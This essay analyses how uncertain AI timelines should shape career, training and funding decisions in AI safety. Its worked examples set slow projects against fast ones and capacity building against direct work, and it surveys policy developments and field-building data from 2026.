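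The table also shows that, to match a one-year project, a five-year project must be worth about 1.3 times as much if the median timeline is 12 years, twice as much if it is four, and four times as much if it is two. Short timelines greatly reduce the payoff of a slow project, but an unusually good one can still match a faster project.

### What the formula leaves out

The critical period may last long enough for latecomers to help. If it lasts two years, a five-year project can be useful for at least part of it as long as the period starts more than three years from now. If the median start date is two years away, the chance of finishing in time to help is 35%, compared with 18% for finishing before the period starts. But latecomers would miss the earliest decisions, which may limit what anyone can do afterwards.

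People also do useful work before they finish training. A doctoral student can publish a safety result in the first year. If a fifth of a project's value arrives after one year and the rest after five, the project keeps 28% of its full value under a two-year median timeline (0.2 × 71% + 0.8 × 18%). This is a reason to include real work in training from the beginning.

Each person may also have more influence while the field is small. Ord expects AI safety and governance to become less neglected, which makes direct work more valuable now than later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. For example, a field that grows by 40% a year is 5.4 times as large after five years. If an extra person's contribution falls in proportion to the field's size, someone working today contributes 5.4 times as much as someone who joins in five years. With a four-year median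 timeline, the risk of being late reduces the later person's expected contribution by a further factor of only 2.4. The real effect of growth is probably smaller, because a larger field has better tools and more mentors.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Smart, well-informed experts disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Many of the experts also have wide ranges. In March, even Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, gave an 80% interval that spanned more than two decades. Ord thinks a policymaker could fairly summarise that forecast as "it could be next year, or it could be 6 presidential terms from now".

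Governments can misuse this uncertainty by planning for whichever credible date is most convenient and ignoring the chance that AI arrives at another time. They may also wait for the experts to agree. But Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude measures will still be possible.

He recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it more weight than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more of this. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival, and so are doing less work that takes five years or more.

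Ord's main example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. He had the same worry about timing before writing *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, and has since met many people who say it led them to work on those risks. He also points to Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined.

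Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it remains their best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. The best option is often several times better than the next best, so it can lose some of its value and still be the best.

The 80% figure depends on Ord's forecast. With a four-year median, the book keeps 42% of its value under the formula, and with Christiano's estimate only 13%. Ord's examples are also projects that succeeded. Most new organisations never attract 10,000 members, and their founders can't know beforehand which will. His reasoning still holds for someone with good evidence that a slow project would be exceptional, but fewer projects meet that standard as the expected date gets closer.

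### A choice between two careers

A first-year university student compared learning machine learning full-time, to start safety research as soon as possible, with staying at university to build stronger foundations and perhaps help the field grow. The student assumes that short and medium timelines are equally likely. The student estimates that starting now produces 5 units of impact if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium, because the person never builds deep foundations. Staying at university produces nothing if timelines are short and 50 units if they are medium.

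- Start now: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5
- Build foundations: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

The slower path has a much higher expected payoff. Even if the chance of short timelines is 80%, its expected payoff is 10, compared with 4.4 for the faster path. The two are equal when that chance, p, satisfies 5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p), which gives about 91%.

The student admits that the numbers are invented, and changing them makes a large difference:

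| Assumption | Starting now is better if the chance of short timelines exceeds |
|---|---|
| The student's numbers | 91% |
| Foundations produce 10 units with medium timelines, instead of 50 | 62% |
| Starting now produces 20 units with short timelines, instead of 5 | 71% |
| Both changes | 29% |

If "short" means within five years, the formula gives a 25% chance of short timelines for a median of 12 years, 58% for a median of four years and 82% for a median of two. Building foundations is better in all three cases with the student's numbers, but with both changes, starting now is better for the two shorter medians.

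The result depends heavily on the figure of 50 units, which means that a few years of preparation would make the student 25 times as useful. Founding a successful organisation might do that, but an ordinary degree probably wouldn't. The paths also don't need to be as separate as they are in the example. A student can do a three-month fellowship in the summer and return to university in the autumn, with better evidence about what each path would achieve.

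### The case for concentrating on early arrival

People who want to concentrate on an early critical period point out that the world would be least prepared for it. If it comes in 2027, few laws will have faced a real test, and an extra person may fill a gap that nobody else would. If it comes later, there will be more help, as Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015, and probably better AI tools. It is also easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's.

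Christiano thinks labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, because a rival could otherwise steal their methods and race ahead just when the labs needed to slow down. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, better security would take months, possibly 6 to 12. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems are in charge and an individual could no more stop them than stop the US military. Nobody who starts a doctorate now can finish in time to reduce the risk of a takeover next year.

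Some urgent work, such as delaying the critical period, would also help people with slower plans. If labs or governments postponed it by a year, a five-year project's chance of being ready would rise from 18% to 25% with a two-year median timeline, but only from 75% to 79% with a 12-year median. People training for the long term therefore have a reason to support a slowdown, especially if they expect AI soon.

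But an extra person may achieve little if AI comes very early. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well, and Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping it under control. If they are right, early work is valuable mainly for gaining time, and someone who can't help with that may do more good by preparing for AI that arrives later.

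Concentrating on one date also carries a risk if nothing happens by then. Ord fears that many people will read *AI 2027* as predicting transformative AI in that year, and will dismiss the scenario when the year passes without it. Mowshowitz, who has much shorter timelines than Ord, agrees that a plan with no fallback after 2027 is bad, but he is equally critical of plans that assume there is more time.

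Two people who agree about the dates can still disagree about what to do, because the choice also depends on how much more a slow project would achieve than a fast one, how much an extra person could change if AI came early, and how much help would arrive later. For a five-year project, these estimates may matter more than the dates. Moving the median from 12 years to two roughly triples the advantage the project needs to match a one-year alternative, while in the student's example the advantage of building foundations could easily be fivefold or 25-fold. For a ten-year project, the same change raises the required advantage about thirteenfold, so the dates matter far more.

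### What a student, an official and a funder should do

A student usually gives up little influence by training, but waits the longest to become fully useful. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, warned students in a June 2026 talk that the route from a doctorate to a permanent university post is no longer safe if AGI arrives within three years. A single request to a new model might overtake two years of their work. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), he recommended subjects that benefit from growing computing power, and also suggested interpretability, safety and governance.

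Phillip Isola of MIT still thinks a doctorate is worthwhile. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Isola (2026) asks students who expect AI to solve their problem in N years, "What if N years becomes 10N?" Isola adds that a doctoral student can change direction when the field does. *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Chu, 2026) predicts that policymakers and companies will value trustworthy people who can keep up with the machines and direct them.

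Their arguments support a flexible doctorate better than a rigid one. If the median time until the critical period is four years, a student has a 42% chance of finishing a five-year degree before it begins, but an 84% chance of finishing a first-year project. It therefore makes sense for students to choose a supervisor who will let them publish early, change subject and take leave for an urgent job. A student who has to prepare for three years before producing anything needs a much stronger reason to start the degree.

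A mid-career official with fifteen years in government already has contacts and trust that a student would need many years to build, and can use them immediately. If timelines are short, the official should usually stay and spend a few weeks learning about AI, because retraining as a researcher would mean giving up this rare advantage. The official might also consider leaving an influential post for a route that leads to a more senior one in four years. If the median estimate for the start of the critical period is also four years away, there is an even chance that it starts first, so the senior post would need at least twice the influence to justify the move.

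American officials also have to consider elections. Kokotajlo's March forecast gave a 28% chance that AI would reach his milestone during the current presidential term and a 35% chance that it would do so during the next. An official who might lose their job in January 2029 has good reason to build relationships with both parties and to train colleagues who are likely to remain.

A funder can prepare for several dates at once. Suppose it has one budget for AI that arrives within five years and another for AI that arrives later, and each doubling of either budget brings the same extra benefit. The best split matches the probabilities of the two cases. The early case gets 25% of the money if the median forecast for AI's arrival is 12 years away, and 58% if it is four years away. If money does twice as much good in the early case, those shares rise to 40% and 73%. In practice, many grants help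 in both cases, so the division would be less strict.

The funder should also consider what others are spending. Coefficient Giving provides so much of the field's money that its choices largely determine the overall balance between short and long timelines, so a smaller donor may do the most good by supporting whichever case Coefficient Giving neglects. If funders do this well, students and officials have less need to hedge in their own careers. One person can spend ten years building an institute while another prepares for an emergency next year, each doing the work that suits them.

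## When should effort move from building capacity to using it?

A funder who divides money between early and late AI still has to decide when each grantee should stop preparing, a kind of choice mathematicians call a stopping problem. Training that nobody uses before the critical period ends is wasted. But a field that puts everyone on urgent work stops growing, and if the period turns out to be long, it will have fewer people in the later years than it could have had.

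### A rule for switching

A sensible rule is to keep building capacity while an hour of it yields more than one hour of equally good direct work before the critical period ends. Suppose an experienced researcher spends 300 hours training a newcomer, who starts useful work after a year. From then on the newcomer's work is worth 400 hours a year of the researcher's own time. If there is an even chance that the newcomer would have entered the field anyway, the training adds 200 hours a year. With T years left until the period ends, and T greater than one, each hour of training yields

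200 × (T − 1) / 300

hours of work. That is 2 hours if four years remain and 0.67 if two remain. The figure is exactly one at two and a half years, and after that the researcher should stop taking newcomers.

Other kinds of capacity building have different deadlines. All the numbers here are invented, but the differences between the rows are realistic:

| Activity | Hours spent per recruit | Wait before they start | Hours of work added per year | Stop when the end is nearer than |
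|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping an experienced engineer change career | 100 | 3 months | 400 | 6 months |
| Training a newcomer | 300 | 1 year | 200 | 2½ years |
| Running a student group | 500 | 4 years | 400 | 5¼ years |

Different parts of the field should therefore switch at different times. Someone who recruits engineers can continue almost to the end, long after student groups have stopped being useful.

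When the end date is uncertain, the researcher can average over the possibilities. If the period is equally likely to end in one year or in six, training a newcomer yields nothing in the first case and 1,000 hours in the second. The average is 500 hours, more than the 300 spent on training, so the training is worth doing despite a 50% chance that it yields nothing.

The words "equally good" also matter because some hours of work are worth more than others. If a bill under debate makes an hour of advice this month worth three ordinary hours, the researcher should spend the month advising instead of training people, even with four years left. Trainees who go on to train others count only for the direct work that eventually results. Otherwise a field could appear to be doing well by adding recruiters indefinitely, even if nobody did any direct work.

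### Signs that the period has begun

If the critical period has begun, we should see governments with important decisions still open, labs asking outsiders for help, and AI systems doing much of the work of AI research. The first two signs can also appear earlier. Both were visible in 2023, when Britain was setting up its taskforce and the leading labs had agreed to let it test their models, but AI systems were not yet doing much research. If the field had moved everyone to direct work then, it would have lost much of its growth over the next two years.

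By late 2026 all these signs were present. In September a parliamentary committee wrote to Britain's AI minister about the Hugging Face breach, asking whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new laws (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). That month Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that companies must slow down so that safety work could keep up. He promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and by November Anthropic had begun working with some.

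The evidence on automated research comes mostly from the labs, but the British government's own experts take it seriously. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute told Burnham OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The institute also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

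Four developments that autumn show what there was to influence:

| Development | Position in early December 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model put back from November to January | How much security and alignment is enough to start |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | A proposal to other labs | The limits, how to measure them, who checks |
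| Britain's "Manchester Compact" | A goal for its presidency of the G20 in 2027 | The text, the technical standards, who signs |
| The new US Congress | Democrats take control of both houses in January | Whether a strong AI bill passes and the president signs it |

Anthropic delayed the training run by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continued. The decision may matter more as a precedent, because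 a leading lab held back a model without an incident forcing it to.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appeared on the same day as Amodei's announcement. It proposed limits that would change over time on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before AI passes each new threshold. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The proposal commits nobody to much without agreed numbers, and Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But the lack of numbers also gives outside experts an unusual chance to suggest some.

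The Manchester Compact is just as unfinished. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists what Burnham wants other countries to accept: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents openly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should be kept from people who would misuse it. Diplomats will need technical advice on each of these.

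The law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Committees that plan hearings in January need staff and witnesses who already understand the subject.

### Is influence at its peak?

Those who think influence is peaking worry that people may soon be unable to change course. Burnham said AI could be approaching a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Hashim and Irwin reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic said in October that he now thought this more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. They also quoted Abdul El-Sayed, then a candidate for the Senate in Michigan, who wanted to ban superintelligence and warned that "we may get to a point at which we cannot act".

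Early drafts also tend to last. The governments that agreed the 1963 nuclear test ban went back to a draft from the year before. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and later negotiators will probably start from those standards.

Others expect the largest decisions to come later. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that this would probably require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter than that. He and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he agrees that AI has reached its "most treacherous stretch" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In the nearer term, Barker expects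 2027 to be hugely important for regulation (Barker 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

Both sides have reason to use trained people now, but they disagree about when the critical period will end, and therefore about whether to keep training more. On the example's numbers, a mentor who expects everything to be settled by the end of 2027 should already have stopped taking newcomers, while one who expects years of slowdown and negotiation should continue. A successful slowdown would also give the trainees more time. All four developments run into 2027 without a binding rule, so closing training programmes would be rash, but anyone who could advise Congress or the G20 should probably put off other plans.

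### Prepared experts and proposals in use

The AI Security Institute is the clearest example of capacity being ready when a government wanted it. Three years after Britain created it, the institute was briefing the prime minister, drafting standards and preparing to help other countries test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with bringing top technical staff into government for less than companies pay. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

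Burnham might have acted without the institute, since he had also spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and a cyberattack, probably AI-assisted, had just hit the government department that pays benefits. But he could hardly have promised technical standards within weeks if nobody in government had spent years testing models. Even with that expertise, the institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its access has been under threat.

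Several proposals from late 2026 resemble ideas that outside researchers had already worked out, though this doesn't prove that anyone borrowed them. Amodei wants American law to require labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. Lifland and his colleagues had already written about this idea as "deployment lags", and in August the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out ways to slow AI development within one country. Because they had models of AI progress ready, they could estimate within a day that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Without that estimate, officials considering such a law would have to rely on the company's own claims about its effect.

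*Coordinated Pausing*, published by GovAI in 2023, describes a scheme in which a developer pauses some of its work if its model fails tests for dangerous abilities. Other developers are told of the failure and pause related work too, and everyone resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. OpenAI followed part of this scheme in September 2026 when it stopped training its most capable models, although it was responding to an incident rather than a failed test. No agreement required its competitors to stop. GovAI had a well-developed plan for that step, but the companies had not adopted it.

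California's reuse of a vetoed bill is still the better evidence for preparing proposals early, because the connection is explicit. For the ideas about pacing, researchers could learn more by asking the people who drafted the companies' plans what they had read.

### How the field divides its effort

Funders still spend heavily on building capacity. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, and in early 2026 its 11 staff made up a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking staff. Asya Bergal joined in 2021 and split her time between this team and technical research grants. She moved to capacity building full-time because she thought it was several times more effective, perhaps ten times. By 2026 she thought the opportunities in technical research had become significantly better. Under the rule, the gap would also be smaller, since recruits have less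 time left to do enough work to justify the effort of building capacity.

Bergal still thinks too few people work on capacity building. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she argues that many new hires at organisations such as Apollo Research, METR, GovAI and the AI Security Institute could found or help start a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that anyone able to do this should strongly consider it, but didn't know how many of them could. He described MATS and Redwood as two approaches to getting more safety research done, with MATS training researchers and Redwood mostly doing the research. He found it very unclear which had worked better, but thought MATS was at least competitive and that any rule of thumb against joining it early had proved wrong.

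Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, thinks the two kinds of work are complementary and that researchers should spend more of their time on capacity building. Adam Kaufman's career supports this view. Kaufman met Shlegeris through a student group, did MATS at Redwood and stayed on as a researcher, so each organisation relied on the other. The rule also changes slightly because research can attract or teach people. If an hour of research brings in another 0.3 hours of later work this way, an hour of training has to yield 1.3 hours to match it. In the example, the mentor should then stop taking newcomers about three years before the end instead of two and a half.

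The training system favours research. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites an estimate from two training organisations that only about 300 people will complete non-research fellowships in 2026, roughly a seventh of the number completing research fellowships. When the policy institute IAPS ran a fellowship, thousands applied for places, but only a few qualified people applied to help run it.

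80,000 Hours also claims a large return for BlueDot Impact, whose seven staff have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Nearly 1,000 of those people now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of them 10% more likely to join the field, that would equal nearly 100 careers. But McAleese's count of the whole field is also close to 1,000, so either BlueDot has taught most of the field or the two sources define a safety job very differently. Many of the same people also took fellowships or belonged to student groups, so more than one programme may count the same person. 80,000 Hours is a capacity-building organisation, so it has an interest in the result.

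Suppose the 100 careers are real and have lasted two years on average. Even if all seven staff had worked at BlueDot for the full five years, it would have gained 200 years of work from 35 years of staff time, or nearly six hours for each hour spent. If its courses had made only a fifth of the difference that 80,000 Hours assumes, it would still have gained more than one hour for each hour spent.

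People may hesitate to switch because it is hard to switch back. 80,000 Hours finds that direct workers move into capacity building more easily than the reverse. One commenter on Bergal's essay suggested that a funder insure approved people by promising them $2,000 to $5,000 a month, for up to five years, if their new organisation fails and they can't find another decent job. The commenter expected most of them to find work within months, so the promise would cost little.

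### Money from Anthropic

A large amount of new money may soon change what the field lacks. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, a pledge worth $112 billion at the initial share price. The company also matches employees' donations, in some cases three to one. Many of its founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours causes such as AI safety and global health, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $112 million a year, about three quarters of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave in 2025. If 10% did, it would be over $1 billion a year.

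None of this is certain, because the pledges are "voluntary, revocable" and their value rises and falls with the share price (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Anthropic is separately committing 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, but its example of what the fund might pay for is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and says the company will keep its own safety research inside the business.

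In March, a commenter on Bergal's essay argued that the expected donations were a reason to build capacity at once, because when money is plentiful the field will lack people and projects worth funding, and these take time to develop. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that non-profits are already preparing to expand. They would be wise not to take on permanent costs before the money arrives. But a funder with savings has a good reason to spend them sooner, since its money will matter less if the donations come. It could prioritize evaluators such as METR that refuse money from lab employees.

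### Ord's advice, twelve years later

Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project in effect gave an early answer to when capacity building should give way to research. He favored growth first and specific research later, with roughly the next decade for growth and the decades after that for research. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The most prominent researchers among them said 2050. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away.

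Given that survey, this was a reasonable central estimate. But a median of 2040 leaves a large chance of an earlier date, and Cotton-Barratt showed within a year that this chance was a reason to do more direct work immediately. The advice was better than the forecast behind it, because Ord's decade of growth was due to end in 2024, about two years before the signs of a critical period became hard to dismiss.

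The growth proved useful. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full-time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017, three years after the essay, to over a thousand in 2025, or about 50% a year. If growth at that rate had begun a year sooner, the field would have been about 50% larger by 2025. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because some of the growth came from public interest in language models, which recruiters could not have made happen sooner.

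Ord had also warned that a movement might change its values or collapse if it grew too fast. Bergal counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism whose cryptocurrency exchange failed in 2022, among the substantial harms that came with growth. One commenter on her essay argued that this kind of capacity building has probably done more harm than good if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count among its results. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for the labs should also credit it for the wide concern about catastrophic risk, and that without it the world would face the same dangers more blindly. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the movement, which neither Bergal nor the commenter can prove.

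When the Effective Altruism Forum promoted Ord's essay again in 2026, it asked readers whether the movement should have focused more on growth. One reader thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that other projects had repeatedly drawn people away from its best sources of growth. Another suspected that the movement had given too much say to people who expected AI soon.

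The case for delaying specific research has held up less well. Much early technical work suited the wrong kind of system, as Ord predicted. But early research also produced mentors, whom the field is short of in 2026. Ord's exception for early research that builds capacity therefore mattered more than he suggested. Paul Christiano and Chris Olah were both publishing on AI safety by 2016, and Olah later taught Neel Nanda, who now trains others. If they had waited until 2024, newcomers would have had far fewer people to learn from.
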